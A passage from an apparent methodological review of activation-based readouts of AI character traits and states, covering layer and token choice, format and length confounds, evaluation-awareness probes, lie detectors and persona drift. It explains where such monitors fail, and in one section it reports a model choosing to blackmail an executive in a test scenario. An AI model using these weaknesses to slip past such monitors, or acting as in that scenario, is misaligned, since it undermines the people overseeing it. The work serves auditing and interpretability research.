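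The score was already 0.50 at layer 1, where little beyond the words themselves is available, so the statements probably differed in wording as well as in personality. For example, one statement that matches extraversion is the fragment "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks", while one that does not match is a full sentence in the first person. Later layers could separate the statements better because they represent personality more clearly, because they represent these differences in form more clearly, or both.

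### Why the best layer is hard to find

Many researchers try every layer and keep the one that scores highest. Noël tested how stable that choice is for probes of test recognition by repeatedly resampling the test prompts. The best layer moved across a median of 26% of the model's layers, or about seven in a 28-layer model, and across 83% in the worst case. This instability undermined Manek's claim about larger models.

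An unstable best layer can be harmless. If ten layers separate the prompts equally well, chance determines which ranks first, and any of them will do. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer 44% of the way up each of their three models before running the experiment. In a later search over ten depths, the AUROC at that layer, averaged over truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model could answer a question, was within 0.004 of the best.

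But one layer may separate the prompts by their layout and another by signs that they are tests, even if both layers have the same AUROC.

The lie detectors show how this can mislead a search. Von Klinski and colleagues held out part of each probe's training data and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on that part. For two of the older probes, this would have selected layers 4 and 5 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. One contrasts facts stated under honest and dishonest instructions, and the other contrasts "Yes" and "No" as answers to "Are you being deceptive?"

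This probably happens because such examples are too easy. "Yes" and "No" are different words, so even a very early layer can tell them apart. Once a layer separates the examples perfectly, no later layer can score higher, so the rule picks the earliest one that does. Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem because those examples contain the same difference in wording. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore used separate role-play data to choose layers 22 and 36 for these probes.

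The table compares the two choices on three of their tests, with true answers as the positive cases.

| Probe | Layer | As written | Shared persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts under honest and dishonest instructions | 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.520 |
| Facts under honest and dishonest instructions | 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.505 |
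| "Are you being deceptive?" | 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |

Moving the first probe to layer 22 greatly improved its score on responses as the model wrote them, but slightly lowered it under the shared persona, where the prompt no longer reveals the answer. On the compliance test, the probe went from near chance to ranking obedient wrong answers above disobedient correct ones most of the time. Much of the stronger signal at the later layer therefore seems to have concerned obedience rather than lying. A search for the best sycophancy layer could go wrong in the same way if every sycophantic example follows an instruction to flatter.

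### How taking the maximum inflates a score

Luck in picking the best layer is one reason why content-free directions score above 0, and a short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a direction's AUROC differs from 0.5 at each layer only by luck, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation s. If a researcher searches k independent layers and reports the largest distance from 0.5, the median result m satisfies

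2Φ(m/s) − 1 = 0.5^(1/k)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With s = 0.05, a single layer chosen in advance gives a median of 0.03. The best of four layers gives 0.07 and the best of 44 gives 0.12, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.62 from luck alone.

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so testing each one is not an independent try. Noël estimated that searching the layers of the 15 models Chaudhary and colleagues studied was equivalent to testing between 4 and 44.5 independent layers, depending on the model. At the median, luck in choosing the layer could account for 30% of the published score.

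Scoring the chosen layer on fresh texts removes this inflation. Noël also tried excluding the first and last layers from the search, because they behave differently from the rest. On new framings, the exclusion changed the generalizability coefficient by somewhere between −0.283 and +0.244, so it might have helped or harmed. Noël withdrew the recommendation to exclude those layers and suggests reporting how often each layer comes out best under resampling.

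### The best layer for steering

Steering studies often publish a best layer for a trait, but that layer may not be the best one for an auditor to read the trait from. Reading a trait requires that the relevant information has reached the layer, while steering also requires enough later layers to turn the added direction into different behaviour. The last layer may therefore be almost useless for steering even if it is excellent for reading.

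*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared the best layers for reading and for steering emotions, rather than traits, in three models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes trained on sound and images recognised emotions in text best at layer 27, the last layer, while steering worked best at layer 20. Adding a direction for joy at layer 27 raised an outside classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, about the same as a random direction did.

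Across the three models, the best layer for reading ranged from 29% to 100% of the way up the network, and the best layer for steering from 48% to 74%. In one model, unlike the other two, the best reading layer came before the best steering layer. An auditor therefore cannot find the reading layer by moving a fixed distance from the steering layer.

The reported 26-fold advantage of steering in the middle-to-late layers is approximate and exaggerates the difference, because it compares adding the direction at four layers together, which raised the probability of joy by 0.55, with adding it at layer 27 alone. Adding it at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27, but with only 30 prompts the 95% confidence interval just included zero.

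Other studies also found that a layer that is good for reading is not necessarily good for steering. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer where probes worked nearly at their best did not change the model's behaviour, because the effect faded within a few layers. When a range of layers was steered, the effect lasted through to the output. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), on speech-recognition models, found that the best layers for reading and steering were far apart for a speaker's sex in one model (layers 9 and 23) but adjacent for a speaker's age in another (layers 13 and 12).

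The way layers are chosen for personality steering illustrates why such layers don't transfer. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) added a very small amount of each Big Five direction at each layer while the model processed neutral prompts. For each trait, they chose the layer where this most changed the next-word probabilities. They then steered with a weight of 0.8 at that layer and 0.2 at a second layer chosen for each prompt.

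This is a sensible way to find where a model is sensitive to steering. But the measure counts any change in the next word, whether or not it relates to personality, and doesn't show how well agreeableness can be read at that layer. A layer chosen this way needs a new test before anyone uses it for measurement.

### Before the reply and during it

The choice of token can determine whose state a score describes. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a good reply. In one, a user has just put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The researchers read the emotion scores at the punctuation near the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The two sets of scores barely correlated (r = 0.11). The "loving" score rose at the colon in every case, whatever the user felt.

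They then let the model write 20 tokens and averaged the scores over them. The scores at the colon predicted this average better (r = 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). The scores at the end of the user's message seem to be closer to the user's emotion, and those at the colon closer to the reply the model is about to write.

The figure of 0.11 would probably be higher in ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose prompts in which the user's and the assistant's emotions differ. Twenty tokens also cover only the opening of most replies, so the score at the colon may predict the rest less well. Even so, an auditor who reads a score at the end of a user's message could mistake the user's mood for the model's.

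In further experiments with dialogues, the model used separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's, and the two were almost at right angles. The direction for the current speaker's emotion was nearly the same in the user's turns and the assistant's. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference, so neither direction is specific to the assistant. An average over a whole conversation would therefore mix the two speakers' emotions. If trait directions work the same way, a readout of the assistant's character should use only the assistant's turns, and it could still be wrong when the assistant writes dialogue for a villain.

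Researchers who study character traits do not all read the score from the same tokens. Wu and Henriksson average over the tokens of the response, as do Zeng and colleagues. Lu and colleagues did the same when they built directions for 240 traits. Bhandari and colleagues use the last token of the text, as do Cintas and colleagues. Two scores for agreeableness may therefore come from different parts of an answer.

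The lie detectors vary even more in which tokens they use. One averages over all of a statement's tokens except the last five, another uses the final token of the answer, and a third uses the yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question. Von Klinski and colleagues kept each probe's own rule, so differences between the probes reflect the choice of token as well as the training data.

The new probe reads the token that marks the end of the model's turn. This token is the same in every conversation and means little by itself, so any difference in its activation has to come from the preceding text. The colon before a reply has the same advantage. A score read from the last word of an answer may partly reflect the word itself.

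### One conversation, three scores

An invented conversation shows how much the rule can matter. A user shares a short story, says it is going to a publisher tomorrow and asks for an opinion. The first 10 tokens of the assistant's 100-token reply praise the story, the next 80 describe serious problems with the plot, and the last 10 offer help with a new draft. Suppose a sycophancy readout scores each token of praise 6, each token of criticism 1 and each token of the closing offer 3, because the offer is warm but not flattering.

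| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First response token | 6 | 6.0 |
| Last response token | 3 | 3.0 |
| Response average | (10 × 6 + 80 × 1 + 10 × 3)/100 | 1.7 |

With a cut-off of 2.5, the first two rules would flag the reply as sycophantic and the third would not. If the assistant had written the same praise but 380 tokens of criticism instead of 80, the average would have fallen to about 1.2 and the other two scores would not have changed.

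A separate cut-off for each rule would not solve the problem. Suppose a second reply criticizes the story for 90 tokens, scoring 1 on each, then gives in and calls it ready to send in the last 10 tokens, scoring 6 on each. Its average is 1.5. The first reply scores as far more sycophantic under the first-token rule, the second scores as more sycophantic under the last-token rule, and their averages are almost level. Many people would consider the second reply worse, because it withdraws an honest judgment to please the user.

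Each rule measures something different. The first token shows how the model is about to begin, the average describes the text as a whole, and the last token may reflect how the answer ended. Before looking at the scores, an auditor has to decide which of these matters. The example uses the same direction for every rule, but researchers often build a new one for each, which adds another source of disagreement.

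### When the chosen token misses the signal

A poor choice of token can make a property seem absent. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built test-recognition probes for six open models from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They read the score at the last token of each new prompt. For every model, the probe at at least one layer had an AUROC above 0.7.

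In Nemotron-49B, however, the AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and around chance in later ones. Anyone who read the last token at a middle layer, a common choice, would have concluded that the model did not distinguish tests from ordinary use. The middle layers did separate the two when Heidari and colleagues averaged the score over all the tokens.

The average may have detected a difference in form rather than test recognition, because the test set compared real user conversations with questions from an honesty benchmark, which differ in both form and purpose. The good result in the earliest layers is also suspicious, because those layers mostly reflect individual words and their neighbours. That result may have come from how the two kinds of prompt tend to end.

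Some layers of the Olmo models scored below chance, so the probe tended to rank the tests as more like ordinary use than the real conversations were. The scoring rule in Noël's study counts only the distance from 0.5, so such a layer could have been ranked best. An auditor should therefore check the sign of a readout as well as its strength.

Averaging scores over tokens or taking the highest one is not always better than using a single token. Sadeghi and Becker found that in all three of their models, the last token's score separated texts by truthfulness and by sentiment better than the highest score across all tokens.

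In *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (November 2026), Dimofte, Bau and colleagues compared the importance of layer and position more directly. They had two open models navigate small grids, reasoning in writing before each step, and used probes to predict the next move from the activations during this reasoning. They did not measure a character trait.

To choose positions, the researchers used the J-Lens, which uses a model's activation at a given layer to estimate the words that the model is close to saying. They looked for positions where the J-Lens gave the most probability to words about direction, such as "left" or "horizontal". Choosing positions this way needed no labels and no trained probe. At each position, the correct label was the move that the model would make if forced to answer at that point.

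With four possible moves, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. In GPT-OSS-20B, a simple probe reached 0.800 at the selected positions, while one trained and tested at random positions reached 0.655. Accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. The selected positions beat random ones at every layer, by 0.12 to 0.16 in this model and by up to 0.25 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Accuracy still rose with the J-Lens measure when direction words and the two tokens on either side of them were excluded, so the selected positions were not just places where the model wrote "left" or "right".

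It is unclear how well choosing positions by a word list would work for character. Sycophancy has a less obvious vocabulary than a next move does. A list for it might include "brilliant" and "great question", which would favour open praise and could miss a model that quietly drops a correct objection. Probes trained at the selected positions also scored lower when tested at random positions (0.609) than probes trained at random positions did (0.655), so a readout tuned to the most revealing moments may be less accurate in the rest of a conversation.

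### Reading a lasting trait from passing activations

A lasting trait may not have a steady signal. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that their emotion directions mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the current or next phrase. They tried to find a persistent signal with a probe for the emotion a speaker has throughout a dialogue, but the probe failed on ordinary documents, so they did not find one.

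They suggest two ways the model could still hold a lasting state. It might represent the state in a form that no single direction captures. Or it might store the state in its keys and values, which attention keeps for each token so that later tokens can look them up. A projection of the residual stream would then miss the state until the model looked it up.

If character works in the same way, a low score at one moment is weak evidence that the model lacks the trait. An irritable person is not angry all the time, and a sycophantic model may have no opportunity to flatter anyone while it sorts a spreadsheet. Averaging over more tokens from the spreadsheet task would make the score more stable, but not a better measure of sycophancy.

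Passing activations can still be useful. Sofroniew and colleagues gave an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 six versions of a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive, and ran each version 50 times. The "desperate" score tended to be higher for the versions that led to more blackmail, whether it was read over the prompt, at the colon before the reply, in the fixed words that opened the reply or across the rest of the response. However, six versions are too few to show how reliable any of these four ways of choosing tokens is.

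One of these transcripts also shows the risk of averaging over too many tokens. The "desperate" score jumped when the model read a panicked email from the executive, and it was high again when the model decided on blackmail. An average over the whole transcript would have combined the executive's desperation with the model's.

Traits may also leave a steadier signal than emotions do. Researchers usually build trait directions from answers given under an instruction to show the trait throughout, and the model can attend to that instruction at every token. The steadiness might therefore come from the instruction rather than the trait.

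An auditor who reads one conversation therefore has only a small sample of the model's character, however many tokens the conversation contains. A better measure of sycophancy would use many situations that encourage flattery, such as a user sharing a flawed draft, wrongly correcting the model or asking for reassurance, and would read the score from each at a token position chosen in advance. In generalizability theory, the situation would be another facet of the measurement.

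## Topic, format, register and length

Two texts can get different scores from the same direction, layer and token position simply because one is about code and the other is about a divorce. Layout, tone and length can have the same effect. One way to picture this is to write the score as a sum:

score = baseline + trait + topic + format + register + length + remainder

Format is the layout of the text, such as multiple choice or a bulleted list. Register is its tone, such as formal or emotional. Each property adds some amount to the projection, and an auditor sees only the total.

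Suppose a chatbot answers coding questions and gives personal advice, and a sycophancy readout has the terms below, with the baseline and remainder both zero.

| Conversation | Trait | Topic | Format | Register | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Personal advice | 1.0 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.5 | 3.0 |

In January, 80% of the conversations are about coding, so the average score is 0.8 × 0.0 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6. By June, only 40% are about coding, and the average is 0.4 × 0.0 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 1.8. The average triples even though the model is as sycophantic as before in both kinds of conversation.

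A change in the mix of questions can also hide a real change in the model. If an update had halved the trait term to 0.5, the two scores would have been −0.5 and 2.5, and June's average would have been 1.3, still more than twice January's. Weighting June's scores by January's mix of questions gives 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.1, which is 0.5 below January's average and matches the fall in the trait term.

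This correction works only for differences the auditor has recorded. It would not help with two models that answer the same questions at different lengths. The sum also assumes that the terms do not affect one another. People who want advice may give a model more chances to flatter them, in which case some of the gap between 0.0 and 3.0 is real sycophancy.

### A probe that followed format

The clearest measurement of a format effect comes from probes that detect whether a model recognizes it is being tested, not from probes for character traits. Researchers often train these test-recognition probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. To separate the two, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) uses prompts collected for all four combinations of purpose and format.

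The tests in benchmark format came from three standard sets of questions on general knowledge, science and arithmetic. The free-form tests were opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark for understanding dialogue. The free-form ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. To produce ordinary requests in benchmark format, another language model was told to rewrite ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, keeping the original task and not presenting it as a test.

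Length was another possible explanation, since the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the ordinary requests 113. Devbunova therefore selected requests that matched the benchmark questions in length, which left 1,076 of each. Devbunova trained the usual kind of probe on these two groups alone, using the activation at the last token of each prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a second probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as tests at layer 24.

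| Prompts | Usual training | Crossed training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in free form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests in free form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe separated its two training groups almost perfectly, but it labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests once they had a benchmark format. When the requests were rewritten in a formal, academic tone with their layout unchanged, it labelled about 0% as tests. The probe was therefore responding to format rather than register. The benchmark-format result ranged only from 94.3% to 94.6% across the reported layers, so choosing another layer would not have helped.

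Some of the rewritten questions accidentally included an answer, which initially hid part of the format effect. The probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests, but this rose to 94% to 95% after Devbunova removed the answers.

The 94.5% counts as an error only because the requests came from real users. A person shown a question with four lettered options might also take it for a test, and if the model did too, the probe's reading of the model's state was correct. Conversely, in the free-form tests, the first line of a MuTual dialogue is an ordinary remark with little to show that it belongs to a benchmark, so the usual probe's 0.0% may not be a failure.

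That also makes the 100.0% after crossed training look suspicious. Devbunova tested the second probe on new prompts from the same four groups, so it could have learned to tell MuTual's lines from ShareGPT's requests. Both probes also labelled all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use. Crossed training clearly reduced the probe's dependence on format, but it's less clear that the probe then recognised tests.

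A trait readout could have the same fault if its sycophantic examples were written in prose and its candid ones in bulleted lists. The equivalent experiment would include both kinds of answer in both formats.

### Do larger models rely less on format?

Devbunova's result comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, and format may matter less in larger ones. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small open models whether prompts came from a test or real use, and had them explain their answers. An AI judge sorted the explanations by the main reason given.

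In the three models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, at least 90% of the explanations cited format or artificial details, such as a city called "Exampleville". In the two largest models, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-3 Medium, the shares were 66% and 60%. Their explanations more often referred to the purpose of the prompt (17.5% and 19.5%) or identified a benchmark (15% and 17.5%). Only reasoning about the prompt's purpose closely resembles understanding the context, since a model can recognise a benchmark from memory.

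Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the answers of two models. The most influential 5% of tokens supplied about 70% of the signal in the smaller model, Phi-3 Mini, and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. Singh and Chaudhary interpret the difference as a shift from relying on a few format markers to using the wider context. However, a layout can also extend over many tokens, so a more spread-out signal may still reflect format rather than meaning.

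The explanations may not match what determined the models' answers. Format and artificial details also remained the most common reasons given, even in the largest models. And a large model might rely more on context when it answers while its activations still contain format information that a carelessly trained probe could pick up. An auditor therefore can't assume that using a larger model will remove the confound.

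### What the text alone can predict

A text-only baseline shows how much surface features could explain a label. It is a simple classifier trained on the text, with no access to the model's activations, and tested on how well it separates the same examples. Noël did this for the 400 prompts used to score probes for test recognition. A classifier that used counts of 725 different words reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. A classifier that used only length reached 0.595. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated a real request.

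Noël also examined a set of harmful and harmless requests that researchers use to study refusal. Word counts again reached 0.993, and length alone reached 0.799. A readout that measured only the length of the request would therefore have scored fairly well on this set.

These figures show that the test sets cannot distinguish a direction that tracks the intended property from one that tracks wording or format. They don't show that any particular direction tracks wording, or that word counts work better than the probe. The probe had a harder task, because its direction came from different prompts, while the classifier learned from labelled examples in the test set.

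A more predictable set does not always make a probe look better. Length was much more informative on the refusal set, yet the real directions exceeded their content-free baselines by similar margins on both sets. An auditor therefore needs both the text-only baseline and the content-free direction, because only the content-free direction measures what the readout procedure itself would produce.

For character traits, a high text-only baseline is harder to interpret. Sycophantic answers contain more praise than candid ones, so counting how often each word appears should separate them even in a perfect dataset. A more useful baseline would use only features that should not matter, such as length, the number of bullet points and words about the topic. The auditor could then choose test examples on which this baseline does no better than chance. If the readout still separates sycophantic from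 candid answers in those examples, those features cannot explain its success.

Even if a baseline classifier using word counts scores poorly, a readout of character may still be tracking topic or style. Word counts ignore word order, and a model's activations contain many properties of a text that a simple classifier would miss.

### Removing what varies in neutral text

If a confound varies in ordinary text, researchers can try to remove it without naming it. They collect text that should not express the property of interest, find the main directions along which its activations vary, and subtract these from the direction they want to use:

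v′ = v − Σ (v·pᵢ)pᵢ

Here v is the original direction and v′ is the corrected one. The pᵢ are the principal components of the neutral text, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Changes along these components no longer affect readings taken with v′.

Sofroniew and colleagues corrected their emotion directions in this way. The correction made the scores fluctuate less from token to token, but the main findings were the same without it. The findings therefore don't depend on the choice of neutral text or the number of components removed, but the study also gives little evidence of how well the method removes a serious confound.

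The toy direction (3, 4), in which the first number is flattery and the second is length, shows how the method can succeed or fail. If neutral text varies only in length, its main component is p = (0, 1). Then v·p = 4 and

v′ = (3, 4) − 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 0)

which is exactly the correction needed. But suppose that the longer passages in the neutral text also tend to be more flattering, so that p = (0.6, 0.8). Then v·p = 5 and

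v′ = (3, 4) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0, 0)

The method has deleted the signal along with the confound.

It can even damage a direction that had no confound to begin with. Starting from (1, 0), which measures flattery alone, the same p gives

v′ = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The corrected vector has a norm of 0.8, and dividing by that norm gives (0.8, −0.6). A unit of flattery now raises the score by 0.8 instead of 1. The correction has also introduced a bias against long answers, because a unit of length now lowers the score by 0.6, when before it had no effect.

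This risk is probably greater for character traits than for emotions. A transcript can be free of fear, but a model's ordinary answers always show some patience, warmth or care, in varying degrees. The character directions behind the Assistant Axis account for up to a third of the variation in ordinary answers, so removing enough components to explain half of that variation, as in the emotion study, could remove a good deal of character. An auditor could check for this by scoring pairs of texts that differ only in the trait, before and after the correction. If the gap between their scores shrinks sharply, the correction has removed some of the trait.

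### When length is an effect of the trait

Length is a confound when something other than the trait causes it, such as a user's request for a detailed report. But a trait can also make answers longer. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026), an assistant with an extraverted style wrote 146 words per response on average, a neutral one 115 and a conscientious one 90. If extraversion makes a model talk more, removing all effects of length from an extraversion readout also removes part of the extraversion signal.

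Statisticians call a property like this a mediator, because it carries part of the effect from cause to result. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined length as a mediator in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They gave eight models the same tasks with and without a professional role, such as cardiologist, and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. The study concerns roles and written answers rather than character traits and activations, but the same reasoning applies to a readout.

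The roles made answers longer, especially in the Qwen models. The table shows how much the roles changed the Qwen models' scores in all pairs of answers, in pairs where the answer with a role was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the one without, and after a statistical adjustment for length.

| Quality of the answer | All pairs | Similar lengths | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.965 | +0.459 | +0.357 |
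| Complete, usable procedure | +0.687 | +0.225 | +0.205 |
| Avoiding unsupported details | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.009 |

After adjustment for length, 37% of the gain in expert depth and 30% of the gain in procedure remained, so the roles changed more than the number of words. The small increase in unsupported details disappeared, which Ji and colleagues attribute to longer, more specific answers having more room for such details. The roles also made it less likely that answers followed explicit instructions, such as a ban on commas, and adjusting for length hardly changed this effect.

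The unadjusted figures in the first column show the total effect of assigning a role, including any effect through length. The adjusted figures in the last column estimate the effect if length had stayed the same. An auditor who wants to know how a model behaves in use may need the first column, while one who suspects that a readout only measures word count needs the last.

Neither correction is exact. Pairs of similar length may be ones where the role had little effect at all, so comparing only these could understate its influence. Judges may also prefer longer answers, which would inflate the gain in the first column.

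An auditor can separate the two cases more cleanly by controlling length. The auditor would give the model one trait instruction and ask for answers of 100 and 400 words. If the readout changes while blind raters see no change in the trait, length is a confound. The auditor would then let the model choose the length under different trait instructions, to see how much of the trait it normally expresses through length.

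### Separating character from style

Register raises a similar problem, because people judge character partly from tone. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) varied personality and style separately. They told GPT-5.2 to be high in one of the Big Five traits or gave it no trait, and asked for an emotional style, a rational style or no particular style. They also had it play a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer. They generated 20 dialogues per combination in each language, for a total of 1,080 in English and 1,080 in Japanese. An AI judge then rated the personality that the model's words conveyed.

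The table gives estimates of how much of the variation in the ratings came from the assigned trait and how much came from the style, for English dialogues in which the model was a chat partner.

| Trait rated | Assigned trait | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.730 | 0.055 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.065 | 0.638 |
| Extraversion | 0.329 | 0.197 |
| Agreeableness | 0.095 | 0.454 |
| Neuroticism | 0.731 | 0.072 |

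Style affected how conscientious the model seemed about ten times as much as the instruction to be conscientious did. A rational style made it seem more conscientious, and an emotional style made it seem more agreeable. Openness and neuroticism depended mainly on the assigned trait. But when the researchers varied role and left style unspecified, role explained more of the variation in openness (0.424) than the instruction to be open did (0.254), because the model seemed more open in casual chat than in a shop.

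These are a judge's impressions of text, so they don't show that an activation readout has the same weakness. The instruction to be rational may also have made the model more careful, in which case the change in conscientiousness was partly real. The comparison was between instructing the model to show a high level of a trait and giving it no instruction, so a trait it already shows strongly by default had little room to rise. Even so, the results give auditors a reason to check readouts of conscientiousness and agreeableness for the effects of register first.

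Few studies have tested these confounds directly on readouts of character. Some have controlled for one or two of them, such as the work on Big Five features that still responded after paraphrasing. But no study appears to have run an experiment like Devbunova's on sycophancy or any other common character trait, crossing the trait with format and reporting the errors.

The closest test is in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write a response under a neutral prompt, then read it under two other prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical to the byte in both readings, its topic, format, register and length could not explain the difference in activations.

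Nadaf repeated this in four domains, including medicine and code, and found the main directions along which the activations differed in each (the persona directions). The same procedure with other prompts produced directions for style, such as formal or casual, and for topic. Overlap between two sets of directions is scored from 0, when they are at right angles, to 1, when they span the same space. The persona directions from different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average. The directions shared across domains overlapped by 0.182 with the style directions and by 0.097 with the topic directions.

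The model's representation of a reckless speaker is therefore mostly distinct from its representations of style and topic, but not independent of them. Its overlap with style, 0.182, was more than 100 times what random directions would give. By the conversion Nadaf uses for the other overlaps, this corresponds to an angle of roughly 65 degrees, so a readout along the persona directions could still respond noticeably to a change of style.

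Keeping the response fixed also meant that only the description in the prompt changed, so the directions may represent what the model has read about the speaker rather than recklessness in the speaker's words. An auditor needs a readout that detects recklessness without such a description. Adding the directions to the unmodified model made up to 45.4% of its answers broadly misaligned, while adding a random direction had no such effect. This is some evidence that the directions affect behaviour, but it comes from steering one model and doesn't show that they can detect recklessness when the prompt doesn't describe it.

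### Does the persona drift, or only the topic?

The uncertainty about topic matters most when an auditor monitors long conversations. Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis to follow three open models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 in each of four domains. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern was the same with each of the three AI models that played the user.

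Lu and colleagues interpret this as the model slipping out of its usual persona. The assistant and the other characters had answered the same questions, so the axis was not simply a contrast between topics. But bards and ghosts also write differently from consultants, and steering two of the models far from the assistant end produced mystical, poetic prose. A good deal of the axis therefore probably reflects register. A model that answers a grieving user in emotional language could move along it without taking on another persona.

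The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next response, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous response. This pattern would arise if the score mainly followed the current subject and tone, or if the persona responded quickly to the user. In either case, position would depend mainly on the latest message, while the change in position would depend on the last two, which are often similar.

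Lu and colleagues linked the axis more closely to behaviour in a further experiment. They assigned the model one of 275 roles, asked it an unrelated question, then asked a harmful one. The further the first response was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the next response was harmful (r = 0.39 to 0.52). The same 440 harmful questions followed every opening, so differences in their topics cannot explain the correlation.

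However, the openings differed because of the assigned roles. The experiment doesn't show that an equal drop caused by a conversation about grief carries the same risk. It is also hard to tell from the position which persona the model has adopted. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

One conversation shows why the persona explanation is plausible but uncertain. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and its score fell far from the assistant end. After several practical questions, the score returned to the normal range. The model then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests. The refusals look like a return to the assistant persona, but the passport request was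 new, and the model might have been more likely to refuse it than the earlier requests at any point in the conversation.

Asking the same question after different conversations would help to separate the effects of topic and persona. Suppose a therapy-like conversation ends 3 points further from the assistant end than a coding conversation, and the user then asks in both how to sort a list. If the gap falls to 0.5 points, at most 0.5 points of the original difference remained after the change of subject. The other 2.5 could have come from the topic, or from a persona that the model dropped when asked a practical question. Even the remaining 0.5 might reflect the previous subject, because later layers carry earlier context forward. The auditor should therefore also check whether the model responds differently to the same borderline request after each conversation.

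The reverse comparison would keep the topic fixed. The auditor would score two replies to the same message from a distressed user, matched for length and warmth. In the first, the model stays in its usual role and encourages the user to contact friends. In the second, it presents itself as the user's only companion. A good measure of persona should separate these two replies more than it separates an ordinary assistant reply about grief from one about code.

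Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, come closer to this kind of control. They gave Gemma-3-4B-IT emotional messages both in its default setting and with an assigned role, such as an English teacher or a dog. Many of the messages were identical in the two settings except for the line assigning the role. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into narrower features. At the boundary between turns, they discarded features that stopped responding when they changed "You are" to "You're" or "Respond as".

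Some of the remaining features distinguished role-play and storytelling from the default assistant's detached manner, and steering with them moved the model between the two. Danilov and colleagues call the role-play and storytelling state Immersive Simulation Mode. Models sometimes entered it without an assigned role when a user expressed strong emotion, and the assistant became strangely theatrical. Gemma entered the state at once, while Llama-3.1-8B entered it gradually over several turns.

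Danilov and colleagues suggest that these features correspond to drift along the Assistant Axis. Role-play activated the features even when the user's message was the same, which supports the persona explanation. But a role also changes the style of the reply, and the features might respond to theatrical language regardless of who is speaking. Researchers could test this by giving the default assistant two replies that contain the same advice, one plainly worded and one theatrical. If the features and the axis both respond to the theatrical wording alone, a drop in the score during an emotional conversation would be weak evidence that the model's character had changed.

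## Telling related traits apart

A sycophancy readout that is unaffected by topic, format and length can still rise without sycophancy if it also responds to a similar trait. A warm, agreeable model that gives honest criticism might score almost as high as one that flatters. Discriminant validity, the ability of a measure to separate its trait from others, therefore matters most for similar traits, whose directions are also the most likely to overlap.

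### How overlap moves a score

Take two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. In two dimensions they could be

v₁ = (1, 0) for agreeableness and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for sycophancy

If an activation moves by 1 along v₁ only, the agreeableness score rises by 1. The sycophancy score also rises, by (1, 0)·(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6, although only agreeableness has changed.

An auditor who has both scores can undo this mixing. If the activation moves by a along v₁ and by b along v₂, the scores change by

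s₁ = a + 0.6b and s₂ = 0.6a + b

and solving for the two movements gives

a = (s₁ − 0.6s₂)/0.64 and b = (s₂ − 0.6s₁)/0.64

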